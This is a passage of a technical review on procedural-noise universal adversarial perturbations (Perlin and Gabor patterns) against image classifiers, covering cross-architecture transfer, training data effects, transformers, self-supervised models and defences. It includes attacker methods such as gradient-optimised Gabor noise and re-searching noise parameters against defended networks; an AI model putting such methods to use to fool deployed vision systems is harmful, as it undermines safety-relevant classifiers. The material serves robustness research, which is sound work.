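Zhang, Benz and colleagues proposed in an earlier paper, *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), that universal perturbations act as features and photographs as noise. They compared the network's logits, the raw scores for each category before conversion to probabilities, for three inputs: the photograph, the perturbation and the two added together. The perturbation dominates if the logits for the combined image correlate more strongly with those for the perturbation than with those for the photograph.

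They first checked this measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the scores for the combined image had a correlation of 0.88 with those for one photograph and 0.19 with those for the other, and the network gave the combined image the first photograph's label. Across 1,000 pairs, the network gave 445 combined images the label of one of their two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph with the stronger correlation.

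They then tested a perturbation they had optimised to make VGG-19 classify images as "sea lion". When they added it to a photograph, the scores for the combined image correlated strongly with those for the perturbation and hardly at all with those for the photograph. When they added moderate Gaussian noise instead, the correlation with the photograph was still 0.91.

It isn't surprising that the network classifies a pattern optimised for "sea lion" as a sea lion. Untargeted perturbations are the better comparison for procedural noise, and they still dominated, but less strongly than targeted ones. Perturbations made for single images didn't dominate, even though they changed the label.

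Co and colleagues instead conclude from the scattered errors that universal patterns exploit low-level features that belong to no particular category. The two explanations are compatible. A pattern might largely determine the network's scores but leave several categories nearly tied for the highest, so that the predicted category still depends on the photograph. Computing the same correlations for Perlin and Gabor noise would show whether this happens.

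The method used to compute a perturbation probably also matters. The singular vector method and the data-free methods disturb a network's layers without trying to change its labels, so they may behave more like procedural noise. In one of Khrulkov and Oseledets' examples, the attack changed VGG-19's top label for a photograph from "mashed potato", with a probability of 68%, to "flatworm", with only 27%. Procedural noise had a similar effect on the photograph of the tabby cat.

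### Gabor noise optimised by gradient

An attacker with access to the model's weights can also combine the two approaches by keeping the Gabor texture and using gradients to adjust it. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) includes such an attack in ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests whether models withstand attacks they weren't trained on.

Gabor noise suits this approach because it is a weighted sum of kernels. If w is the weight of one kernel, the slope of the attacker's loss with respect to w is

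Σ (slope with respect to each pixel) × (value of the kernel at that pixel).

The attacker can therefore use an ordinary pixel gradient to decide whether to strengthen, weaken or reverse each patch of stripes. Random Gabor noise with identical weights has only a few parameters, but this version has one for every kernel. It can concentrate stripes where they do the most damage to a particular photograph, though it is still limited to shapes that Gabor kernels can form.

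The benchmark fits its perturbations to individual images, so its results don't show how strong a single optimised Gabor pattern would be on many images. An attacker could find such a pattern by averaging the gradient over a batch of photographs, as Zhang and colleagues do for unrestricted patterns. The result would help to explain why optimised perturbations are stronger. If a universal Gabor pattern with optimised weights came close to 94% on VGG-19, random Gabor noise would be weaker mainly because of its parameters, but if it stayed near 60% or 70%, the texture itself would be the limit.

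### Universal perturbations since 2024

*Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) limits how many values the perturbation may change, and adapts the power method to find patterns within that limit. This makes singular vectors even less like procedural noise, which covers the whole image. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) still includes a Gabor attack in its robustness tests.

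Some other attacks use neither gradients nor a fixed texture. For example, Wang, Khosravy and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which also works on a vision transformer. But the direct comparisons between optimised and procedural patterns all use convolutional networks.

They also leave out models that connect images and text. Nie and colleagues' attack on CLIP fits a separate perturbation to each image, so it doesn't show whether Perlin or Gabor noise would be a strong universal attack on these models.

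## Why do different architectures react to the same patterns?

The networks that Co and colleagues tested differ in design, but they all use convolution and were trained on the same ImageNet photographs with similar methods. Any of these shared features could explain why the same Perlin and Gabor patterns fool all of them. Later experiments with other training images, training methods and designs suggest that training matters at least as much as architecture, but most of these experiments used optimised perturbations rather than procedural noise.

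### How similar are the responses?

Co and colleagues compared the universal evasion rates of the same patterns on different networks and found correlations of at least 0.80, so a pattern that fools one network unusually often tends to do so on the others. In their workshop paper, which used only single-direction Gabor patterns, they found correlations of at least 0.74 across three networks.

A high correlation means that patterns that do more damage to one network tend to do more damage to the others. The amount of damage from a single pattern can still differ greatly between networks, as it did for one Perlin pattern across all five.

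Some of the correlation may come from a split between strong and weak patterns. In the longer paper, the distribution of evasion rates for Gabor patterns has two peaks on some networks. If half the patterns were strong on every network and half were weak, and the averages of the two halves were four within-half standard deviations apart, the correlation between networks would be 0.80 even if the rankings within each half were unrelated. But this is probably not the full explanation, because the rates in the workshop paper cluster around a single peak on each network and still correlate at 0.74 or more.

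The adversarially trained network responds much like the other four to Gabor noise but noticeably differently to Perlin noise. Co and colleagues attribute this difference to the thin bands in the Perlin patterns that are strongest on the other networks, which adversarial training partly protects against. So for Perlin noise, the standard and adversarially trained copies of Inception ResNet v2 respond less alike than VGG-19 and Inception v3, which have quite different designs.

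The networks differ more in which photographs they mislabel. Co and colleagues compared how often different networks mislabeled each photograph. The correlation was at least 0.79 among the three Inception networks, but 0.56 to 0.81 for pairs that included ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Photographs that both networks mislabel even without noise probably raise these figures. On any one network, the correlation between Perlin and Gabor noise was about 0.9, so which photographs are mislabeled seems to depend more on the network than on the type of noise.

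Different convolutional networks may also represent image distortions in similar ways. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured the average change that a distortion causes in a network's last hidden layer. Distortions usually caused fewer errors if they affected this layer in a similar way to a change the network had seen in training. The distance between the two effects predicted a Wide ResNet's errors about as well when measured in VGG-19 as when measured in a Wide ResNet. For scattered black and white pixels, the rank correlations were 0.92 with VGG-19 and 0.90 with the Wide ResNet. For fog, they were 0.60 and 0.68. Both designs were trained on CIFAR-10, so their shared training data could explain the result as well as convolution could.

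### Five possible explanations

Co and colleagues mention five possible causes, each of which makes a different prediction.

| Possible cause | How it would work | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early filters | Networks trained on photographs learn filters that resemble Gabor kernels, and striped patterns strongly activate them | Networks with similar early filters react to the same patterns, even if they perform different tasks |
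| Convolution | Applying the same filter everywhere makes a network sensitive to repeated waves | Networks without convolution are less sensitive |
| Training photographs | Networks learn the same regularities from the same photographs | New training photographs change which patterns work, even if the design stays the same |
| Reliance on texture | Networks identify objects by their surface more than their outline, and noise disrupts the surface | Networks that rely more on shape are harder to fool |
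| Brittle features | Networks use faint cues that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can alter | Networks trained on the same labels have the same weak points |

Co and colleagues consider the texture explanation incomplete. It doesn't explain why a barely visible change in texture would produce a completely different label. Procedural noise also disrupts object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as classify them.

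The explanations overlap, so several causes could contribute to the same result. A convolutional network trained on photographs tends to develop Gabor-like filters, these filters respond to texture, and texture may be one of the brittle cues.

The original experiments can't separate the possible explanations because the five networks have so much in common. The adversarially trained network is the only control, and it is a partial one. It shows that training can change how an architecture responds to Perlin noise, but not whether the change occurs in the early filters or in later layers.

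The main evidence for the early-filter explanation is still visual resemblance. In the workshop paper, Co and colleagues propose future work on hidden-layer activations.

### Changing the training images

*Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence on training data. It compares copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, on Stylized-ImageNet or on both. Stylized-ImageNet replaces each photograph's texture with an unrelated one but keeps the overall shapes, so a network has to recognise objects by shape.

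One universal pattern was computed for each network, using gradients and a budget of 10, and tested on the other networks. Patterns from two other architectures trained on ImageNet were also included. The table shows universal evasion rates on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Pattern computed on | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, both | ResNet-50, stylized |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 23.9% | 25.4% | 39.8% |
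| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 92.5% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
| ResNet-50, both | 86.9% | 91.7% | 70.0% |
| ResNet-50, stylized | 56.5% | 69.9% | 92.4% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 50.1% | 38.7% | 44.6% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 66.0% | 51.1% | 49.9% |

The pattern from the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 has little effect on the ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. It raises the error rate from 39.8% to 48.3%, so the model misclassifies at least 14% of the images it otherwise gets right. The DenseNet-121 pattern makes the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassify at least 55% of the images it otherwise gets right. In this case, a pattern transfers better between different architectures trained on the same images than between copies of one architecture trained on different images.

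The comparison is less clear in the other direction. The pattern from the stylized network turns at least 43% of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50's correct predictions into errors, while the one from VGG-19 does so for at least 34%. Training images evidently matter a lot, but sharing them doesn't always matter more than sharing a design.

Co and colleagues conclude that training on stylized images changes which features a network is vulnerable to, without making it less vulnerable overall. They also targeted each of the 1,000 categories with a separate pattern. Patterns aimed at the same category, such as "police van", looked different depending on the network's training images.

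*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports that popular convolutional networks trained on ImageNet have similar frequency sensitivities, usually peaking at middle frequencies. It also reports that networks trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, are mainly sensitive to low frequencies. This is consistent with the idea that networks trained on the same data learn similar weaknesses, although ImageNet and SVHN images also differ in size.

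### Does reliance on texture explain it?

The stylized network is a good test of the texture explanation because texture was a poor guide to the label in its training images. Under the universal pattern computed for it, this network labelled only 7.7% of photographs correctly, almost the same as the 7.5% for the ImageNet-trained network under its own pattern. If reliance on texture caused the vulnerability, the pattern should have done less damage to the stylized network.

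Mintun and colleagues created ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten image distortions that includes Perlin noise, single-frequency noise and concentric sine waves. They used it to measure the error of two ResNet-50s, one with ordinary training and one trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet.

| Distortion | Ordinary training | With stylized images |
|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise | 34.3% | 35.3% |
| Single-frequency noise | 79.0% | 69.2% |
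| Concentric sine waves | 84.7% | 79.6% |

Stylized training helps against the two wave distortions but slightly increases the error under Perlin noise. Mintun and colleagues suggest that this training mainly protects against higher frequencies. Comparisons between rows are less useful, because the benchmark sets the strength of its distortions by the errors they cause rather than by a fixed pixel budget. The low error under Perlin noise therefore doesn't show that it is weaker than a sine wave at the same budget.

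Results for other attacks favour the texture explanation slightly more. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that training on ordinary and stylized images together made ResNet-50 more robust to perturbations computed for single images. It also found that adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to texture and rely more on low frequencies. Kang and colleagues found that training on stylized images somewhat improved results on their benchmark of unforeseen attacks, which includes a Gabor attack.

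Still, a link between shape bias and robustness doesn't mean that one causes the other. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) notes that earlier work found a correlation between adversarial training and shape bias, but that increasing shape bias does not seem to make models robust. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes even the premise that these networks favor texture over shape.

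### Networks without ordinary convolution

The convolution explanation predicts that other designs should be less sensitive to repeated patterns. Tsuzuku and Sato's heat maps show that multilayer perceptrons mostly are, but these networks classify photographs poorly. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers are better comparisons because their accuracy is close to that of convolutional networks. Both divide the image into patches and then combine information across them, transformers through attention and MLP-Mixers through fully connected layers.

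Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, illustrated the possible role of convolution with a tiny classification task. The training set was two grey images, one with a vertical black stripe in the middle and one with a horizontal stripe. They trained a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a transformer of similar size to tell the images apart, then computed perturbations that changed the networks' classifications.

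The perturbation for the convolutional network repeated the stripe across the whole image, while the one for the fully connected network had a single stripe in the centre. The transformer's perturbation was made of square patches. With one of the two attacks, the perturbation needed to fool the convolutional network was about half as large as for either of the other two networks.

This fits the convolution explanation well. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so each extra copy of a stripe can add to the effect. Procedural noise also repeats similar features across the whole image. But a task with two images is weak evidence of how networks handle photographs, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

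They also tested how well perturbations made for single photographs transfer between architectures, with a budget of 16. The figures below are the share of photographs labeled incorrectly.

| Perturbation computed on | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 9.3% | 13.8% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 48.8% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 33.9% | 100% | 40.8% | 32.0% |
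| ResNet-18 | 18.2% | 28.9% | 100% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.7% | 28.4% | 80.6% | 100% |

Perturbations made on ResNet-50 cause ResNet-18 to misclassify at least 77% of the images it had classified correctly, but perhaps only 9% for the transformer ViT-B/16. Perturbations made on the transformer cause at least 27% to be misclassified on ResNet-50. The two types of network clearly have different weaknesses, but architecture may not be the only reason, since this transformer was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Perturbations made for single images also tend to transfer less well than universal ones, so procedural noise might fool transformers more often than these perturbations do.

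Benz and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer was "extremely vulnerable" to universal perturbations. A network can therefore have this weakness without ordinary convolutional layers. But MLP-Mixer applies some layers identically to every patch, so it keeps part of the repetition that the convolution explanation relies on.

### Which frequencies disturb transformers?

The closest available test of procedural noise on a transformer uses sine waves. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) gives a Fourier heat map for ViT-B, based on the whole ImageNet validation set and waves of norm 15.7. The map covers the same range as Yin and colleagues' main ImageNet chart.

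ViT-B was highly sensitive to the higher frequencies on this chart, much as Yin and colleagues found for a convolutional network. Both charts cover only the low end of the frequency range, up to about 0.14 cycles per pixel. A Gabor pattern with a wavelength of 8 pixels falls where ViT-B was sensitive, so it could plausibly disturb the transformer. However, the waves in the test have an amplitude of about 25, well above the usual budgets for procedural noise.

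Other studies disagree about which frequencies affect transformers most. Benz and colleagues found that the transformers they tested seem to rely more on low frequencies than convolutional networks do. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) used an attack that changes the phases of an image's frequency components. Its distortion was mostly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for the other networks. But *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports that a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while Inception v3 was more sensitive to low ones.

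The studies probably disagree partly because they measure different things. A network can use low frequencies to recognise objects and still make mistakes when someone adds a high-frequency wave. The distortion from an attack on a single image also depends on how the attack works. The effect of added waves is the most relevant measure for procedural noise.

Differences in training make it hard to attribute these results to architecture. *RobustART* (2021) points out that many comparisons used strong data augmentation for transformers but not for convolutional networks. With matched training, transformers and MLP-Mixers were more robust than convolutional networks to adversarial noise but less robust to natural noise, such as the distortions a camera might cause. Procedural noise doesn't fully belong to either group, because an attacker chooses it to cause errors but doesn't derive the pattern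 from the network's gradients.

The distortion benchmark ImageNet-C-bar could help compare architectures on Perlin noise, but Mintun and colleagues report only the average error over its ten distortions for ViT-S, the transformer they tested. That average was 41.1%, almost the same as the 41.6% for ResNeSt-50, a convolutional network. It also includes distortions as different as checkerboards and sparkles, so it could hide a large difference on Perlin noise.

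Relying less on texture might also protect transformers, but the results for stylized training give little reason to expect that it helps much. *Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022) cites earlier work that found transformers less biased towards texture than convolutional networks.

None of these studies reports how often a faint, fixed Perlin or Gabor pattern fools a transformer, CLIP, or ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers. Recent work with Perlin noise mostly has other aims. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), for example, uses it to create realistic fog in satellite images.

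### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on images without labels, often by teaching it to produce similar internal representations for two altered versions of the same photograph. Researchers can then use labels to train a simple classifier on those representations. They can therefore change the training method while keeping the architecture and the photographs the same.

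Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50 networks with one trained on labels. All eight learned from ImageNet photographs. The table shows accuracy on clean images, average accuracy under 16 universal attacks, and accuracy under two of those attacks, one aimed at the lowest layer and one at the final layers.

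| Training method | Clean | Average of 16 | Attack on lowest layer | Attack on final layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6% | 47.8% | 41.1% | 3.1% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 45.8% | 36.4% | 1.8% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 2.3% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 41.3% | 28.4% | 2.0% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 40.2% | 42.2% | 4.3% |
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| With labels | 76.1% | 38.0% | 26.7% | 1.9% |
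| SwAV | 75.3% | 37.8% | 10.9% | 2.2% |

The attack on the final layers reduces every network's accuracy to below 5%, so a network can be highly vulnerable to universal perturbations even if its main part was not trained on labels. This is a problem for the brittle-features explanation if brittle features are cues that networks learn by predicting labels. Çağatan and colleagues also cite evidence that the brittle features useful in supervised learning are less useful in self-supervised learning. However, the classifiers on top of all these networks were trained on labels, so they may still rely on some of the same cues.

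Attacking the lowest layer leaves SimCLR with 8% accuracy and DINO with 51%, even though both have the same architecture and were trained on the same photographs. If Gabor-like early filters determined the response, one would expect more similar results, unless the training methods produced quite different filters. Because the attack targets each network's own lowest layer, these results don't show how the networks would respond to one common pattern.

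The training method can matter even more than the table shows. Across the 16 universal attacks, MoCoV1, an early version of MoCoV3, lost 77% of its clean accuracy, while MoCoV2 lost only 39%. Çağatan and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to a non-linear projector, a small additional network that MoCoV2 uses during training.

The effect of switching to a transformer also depends on the training method. With DINO, accuracy fell by 38% for a large transformer and 44% for ResNet-50, so the transformer was slightly more robust. With MoCoV3, accuracy fell by 64% for a transformer about the size of ResNet-50 and 36% for ResNet-50. These results count against a general rule that transformers resist universal perturbations better than convolutional networks, although the researchers had to adapt some of the attacks to work on transformers.

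### Do reused models inherit the weakness?

Developers often start with a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to a new task, such as recognising car models. They may freeze the existing layers and train only a new classifier on top, or fine-tune all the layers on the new images. Co and colleagues warn that if procedural noise exploits the early layers, any network that reuses those layers may inherit the weakness. They left this question to future work.

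Çağatan and colleagues used optimised perturbations to test whether the ResNet-50 networks that lost the most accuracy on ImageNet also lost the most on other tasks. They adapted the eight networks to other image collections, including aircraft, flowers and food, and attacked them again. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Adaptation | Universal attacks | Attacks on single images |
|---|---|---|
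| Frozen layers with a new classifier | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.12 |

A network's vulnerability on ImageNet predicts its vulnerability to universal attacks after fine-tuning, but hardly predicts its vulnerability to attacks on single images. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that universal weaknesses are more deeply embedded in a network than weaknesses to single-image attacks. The correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight networks. A measured correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97.

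These correlations concern overall vulnerability and don't show that the same pattern works before and after adaptation. If the layers stay frozen, a pattern disturbs them as much as it did before on the same photograph. But the new classifier may respond differently, and the photographs will usually be different too.

Fine-tuning can also change which patterns work. In the stylized-training experiment, one ResNet-50 was trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, then fine-tuned on ImageNet alone. The pattern computed on the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fooled this network on 81.9% of photographs, compared with 63.3% for the version without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on very different images might instead make a network less vulnerable to an existing pattern.

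Inheritance seems weaker when the new task needs a more complex model. Çağatan and colleagues found no strong correlation between robustness on ImageNet and robustness in segmentation, where a network assigns every pixel to a category. Robustness on ImageNet didn't reliably carry over to object detection either. They suggest the parts added for the new task matter more than the reused network in these cases.

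Researchers could test Co and colleagues' warning directly by applying the same 1,000 Perlin and Gabor patterns to a network before and after adaptation and comparing how the patterns rank. They could also compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of the network to see how much of the weakness depends on the early layers.

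## Do retraining and filtering protect against procedural noise?

Adversarial training can protect a network well against a fixed procedural pattern if the training perturbations are strong enough, but the network then makes more mistakes on clean photographs. Filtering the noise out of the image helps much less, except on very small images.

The two main papers on procedural noise seem to disagree about adversarial training, but they tested different kinds of it and counted successful attacks differently. Co and colleagues concluded that it did little to stop their attack, while Yan and colleagues called it effective.

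### Two kinds of adversarial training

The standard form of adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), over all δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε.

L is the network's loss on an image x with the correct label y. For each image, an inner search looks for the perturbation δ that maximizes L under the current weights. The training step then adjusts the weights to lower L on the perturbed image. The inner search is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and clips the perturbation to the budget after each one.

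This search could find any Perlin pattern within the budget. A network that withstood the worst perturbation within that budget would also withstand Perlin noise, even if it had never been trained on any. Real networks fall well short of this, but the overlap explains why training on gradient-based attacks might help against Perlin noise, which is generated without gradients.

Ensemble adversarial training takes its perturbations from other, fixed networks instead. Once the network being trained has learned to resist these, the training doesn't produce new perturbations aimed at that network's remaining weaknesses. Co and colleagues tested this kind of adversarial training on Inception ResNet v2.

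| Error under Perlin noise | Ordinary training | Ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 58.2% | 45.9% |
| Any of 1,000 patterns | 87.0% | 79.4% |
| Any of 1,000 patterns, correct label outside the top five | 66.4% | 53.6% |

Both versions of the network mislabel 20.1% of photographs without noise. After correcting for this, retraining protects about a third of the photographs that the fixed pattern would cause the network to mislabel, but only about a ninth of those that at least one of the 1,000 patterns would. To protect a photograph in the second case, retraining has to make the network resist every pattern that would otherwise have worked on it.

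Yan and colleagues also tested ensemble adversarial training on ImageNet, using Inception v3 and one fixed Perlin setting with a budget of about 12. The error fell from 46.6% to 35.3%, a drop of 11.3 percentage points, compared with 12.3 points for the fixed pattern in the table above. The two papers' results largely agree here, and their conclusions differ mainly because of whether the attacker gets one pattern or the best of 1,000.

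In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2019) also found, using other attacks, that adversarial training was more effective against universal perturbations than against perturbations made for single images. A universal pattern has to work on many images, whereas an attacker who can try 1,000 patterns on each image is close to making a perturbation for that image.

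### Stronger training on small images

Yan and colleagues got their best results on CIFAR-10 with PGD-based training. The table gives accuracy under one fixed setting of each noise, again with a budget of about 12.

| Defence | Gaussian | Gabor | Perlin | Simplex, four-dimensional | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-56) | 91.8% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 48.0% | 51.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.2% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
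| TRADES | 85.1% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Random self-ensemble | 85.8% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Convex outer polytope | 65.8% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Diverse ensemble (ADP) | 93.3% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| DeepDefense | 78.0% | 61.4% | 52.8% | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| JPEG compression | 88.6% | 66.9% | 56.7% | 41.4% | 43.7% |

The PGD-trained network is almost equally accurate under every type of noise. Compared with the undefended network, it is about 5 points less accurate under Gaussian noise, which does little harm on these images, and 38 points more accurate under Simplex noise. TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack, gives a similar result.

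Random self-ensemble does about as well without adversarial training. It adds random noise inside the network, during both training and use, and averages several predictions. Yan and colleagues conclude that ensembles help. But the diverse ensemble, which combines several networks trained to make different mistakes, still drops to 61% under Simplex noise, so the random noise may matter more than the averaging.

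The convex outer polytope method trains a network to be provably robust. The network's accuracy hardly varies either, but at 66% it is too low to be of much use.

Two entries in the original table look like misprints, but neither changes the comparison. The undefended accuracy under Gabor noise is printed as "07620", which must mean 0.7620. DeepDefense's accuracy under three-dimensional Simplex noise is printed as 0.3076, but the neighbouring values are 0.4074 and 0.4033, so the correct figure is probably 0.4076.

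### Does it work on ImageNet?

CIFAR-10 has small images and only ten categories, which might make any defence look good. Yan and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that the kind of training matters too.

| Defence | Gaussian | Gabor | Perlin | Simplex, four-dimensional | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception v3) | 78.0% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 73.3% | 32.3% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 74.1% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 71.5% | 55.9% |
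| Feature denoising | 64.2% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.4% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 65.8% | 53.4% | 55.4% | 67.6% | 45.3% |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 55.8% | 55.5% | 70.4% | 34.4% |
| Random resizing and padding | 75.1% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 68.9% | 31.9% |

Feature denoising smooths the network's activations and uses adversarial training. Its accuracy stays near 63% under every type of noise tested, just as PGD training keeps accuracy steady on CIFAR-10. Yan and colleagues don't report accuracy on clean photographs, but under Gaussian noise, which barely affects Inception v3, feature denoising is 14 points less accurate than no defence.

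Feature denoising also doesn't keep the network steady against every universal pattern. Under five optimised universal perturbations, the network labelled only 43% to 48% of photographs correctly, which was worse than the undefended Inception v3 on four of the five.

Ensemble adversarial training improves accuracy most against Worley noise, by about 24 points, and seems to reduce it slightly under Simplex noise. The Simplex result is doubtful because Simplex noise did far more damage to undefended Inception v3 in the same paper's attack experiment, where accuracy was about 50%. If that figure is correct, the training would have helped a great deal.

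JPEG compression discards fine detail when it stores an image. It adds 2 points under Perlin noise and subtracts 2 under Gabor noise, and on CIFAR-10 it makes every result worse. Yin and colleagues explain that such a defence shouldn't be expected to hold because an ordinary network is vulnerable at almost every frequency. If the defence removes the high frequencies, an attacker can find errors in the rest.

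In both tables, the noise settings are the same for every defence, but an attacker could search the four Perlin parameters again for each defended network. The Perlin patterns that Yan and colleagues used have a high sine frequency, which should produce thin bands. Adversarial training protects mainly against thin bands, so broader ones might work better. Nobody seems to have published a parameter search against a PGD-trained network, so its 85% accuracy under Perlin noise may overstate its robustness.

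### Why small filters leave broad bands intact

A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of the values around it. Co and colleagues put one in front of Inception v3 and retrained the network on filtered images. They then tested it with 1,000 Gabor and 1,000 Perlin noise patterns at budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16. The mean and median universal evasion rates fell by 7.2 to 10.8 percentage points for Gabor noise and 13.2 to 16.9 for Perlin noise. At a budget of 16, a typical Perlin pattern would still make the network mislabel at least 40% of photographs.

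One row of pixels shows what such a filter can and can't remove. The window here is three pixels wide, and the numbers are the changes the noise makes to an evenly grey background.

| Stripes | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, one pixel wide | 16, −16, 16, −16 | −16, 16, −16, 16 |
| Sharp, two pixels wide | 16, 16, −16, −16 | 16, 16, −16, −16 |
| Soft, one cycle every eight pixels | 0, 11, 16, 11, 0, −11, −16, −11 | 0, 11, 11, 11, 0, −11, −11, −11 |

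The filter swaps light and dark in the finest stripes, leaves the two-pixel stripes unchanged and only trims the peaks of the soft wave. In general, a window of 2k + 1 pixels leaves sharp stripes intact if they are at least k + 1 pixels wide. Most of the values in a window centred on any pixel in such a stripe come from the stripe itself, so the median is the stripe's own value.

Co and colleagues suspect that the patterns survived because they swing between their lowest and highest values. The example supports this, since a median filter can only output values already in its window. An averaging filter weakens the stripes, but a three-pixel window keeps 80% of the amplitude of a wave with an eight-pixel cycle. A window large enough to erase broad bands would also erase much of the photograph's detail.

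The improvement was about the same at all four budgets, which is odd because the filter has less to remove when the pattern is fainter. Co and colleagues don't report how many clean photographs the retrained network mislabels. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the retraining rather than the filter.

Yan and colleagues found that Gaussian, bilateral and median filters had no clear effect on ImageNet, where they used pretrained networks. A network that hasn't trained on filtered images may lose as much accuracy from the blur as it gains from the weaker noise. But on CIFAR-10, a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar brightness, raised VGG-19's accuracy under Simplex and Worley noise from between 63% and 71% to about 86%.

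Yan and colleagues suggest that the smaller number of categories explains the difference. Texture size could also explain it. Their Simplex grid had a spacing of 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet, so a filter a few pixels wide could average over a whole blob in the small images but only a fraction of one in the large ones.

Retraining with a filter can also create new weaknesses. When Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network behind a filter that removed high frequencies, its accuracy fell from 76% to 71% on clean photographs and from 57% to 40% on foggy ones.

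### An autoencoder for object detection

Song and colleagues replaced the fixed filter with an autoencoder, a small network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on 18,135 clean vehicle photographs, none of which contained Perlin noise. In the test, they ran the noisy images through the autoencoder and then through the object detector YOLOv5. The scores below are mean average precision at different thresholds for how closely a predicted box must match the true one.

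| Box overlap required | Clean images | Perlin noise | Perlin noise, then autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 0.486 | 0.278 | 0.308 |
| At least 75% | 0.300 | 0.168 | 0.160 |
| Average over 50% to 95% | 0.289 | 0.164 | 0.170 |

The autoencoder recovers about 14% of the loss at the loosest requirement and 5% on average. At the 75% requirement it makes the result slightly worse, which Song and colleagues attribute to lost detail. They didn't run clean images through the autoencoder, so the effect of the lost detail on its own is unknown.

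Little in the autoencoder's design would make it remove a texture. The autoencoder halves the image's width and height but stores 32 values at each position, so the encoded version holds more numbers than the original. It is trained only to copy clean images accurately, and a network that copies well may copy the noise bands too.

Song and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. Such an attacker could choose Perlin parameters that produce noise that survives the reconstruction, but would hardly need to, since the fixed pattern already keeps most of its effect.

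A stronger denoiser can do much better against optimised patterns. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) tested DensePure, which repeatedly denoises several copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the label. DensePure reduced the success rate of targeted universal perturbations to 1.0%, but accuracy on clean images fell by 12 percentage points and each prediction took longer.

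### Making the network less sensitive

Co and colleagues argue that training against every kind of attack would be too expensive, and that it would be better to make a network less sensitive to small changes in general. One way is Jacobian regularisation. It works with the Jacobian J(x), the matrix of slopes from the singular vector method, but for the network's final scores instead of a hidden layer. A small perturbation v changes these scores by about J(x)v, and the size of the change has an upper limit:

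‖J(x)v‖² ≤ ‖J(x)‖_F² × ‖v‖².

The Frobenius norm ‖J(x)‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. The method adds a multiple of ‖J(x)‖_F² to the training loss, which pushes the slopes toward zero.

Suppose J has rows (3, −1) and (1, 2). The squared slopes add to 15, and the perturbation (1, −1) has a squared length of 2, so the squared change in the scores can be at most 30. It is actually 17. If training halves every slope, both the limit and the actual squared change fall to a quarter of their original values. But the label may still change if the gap between the two highest scores has also shrunk.

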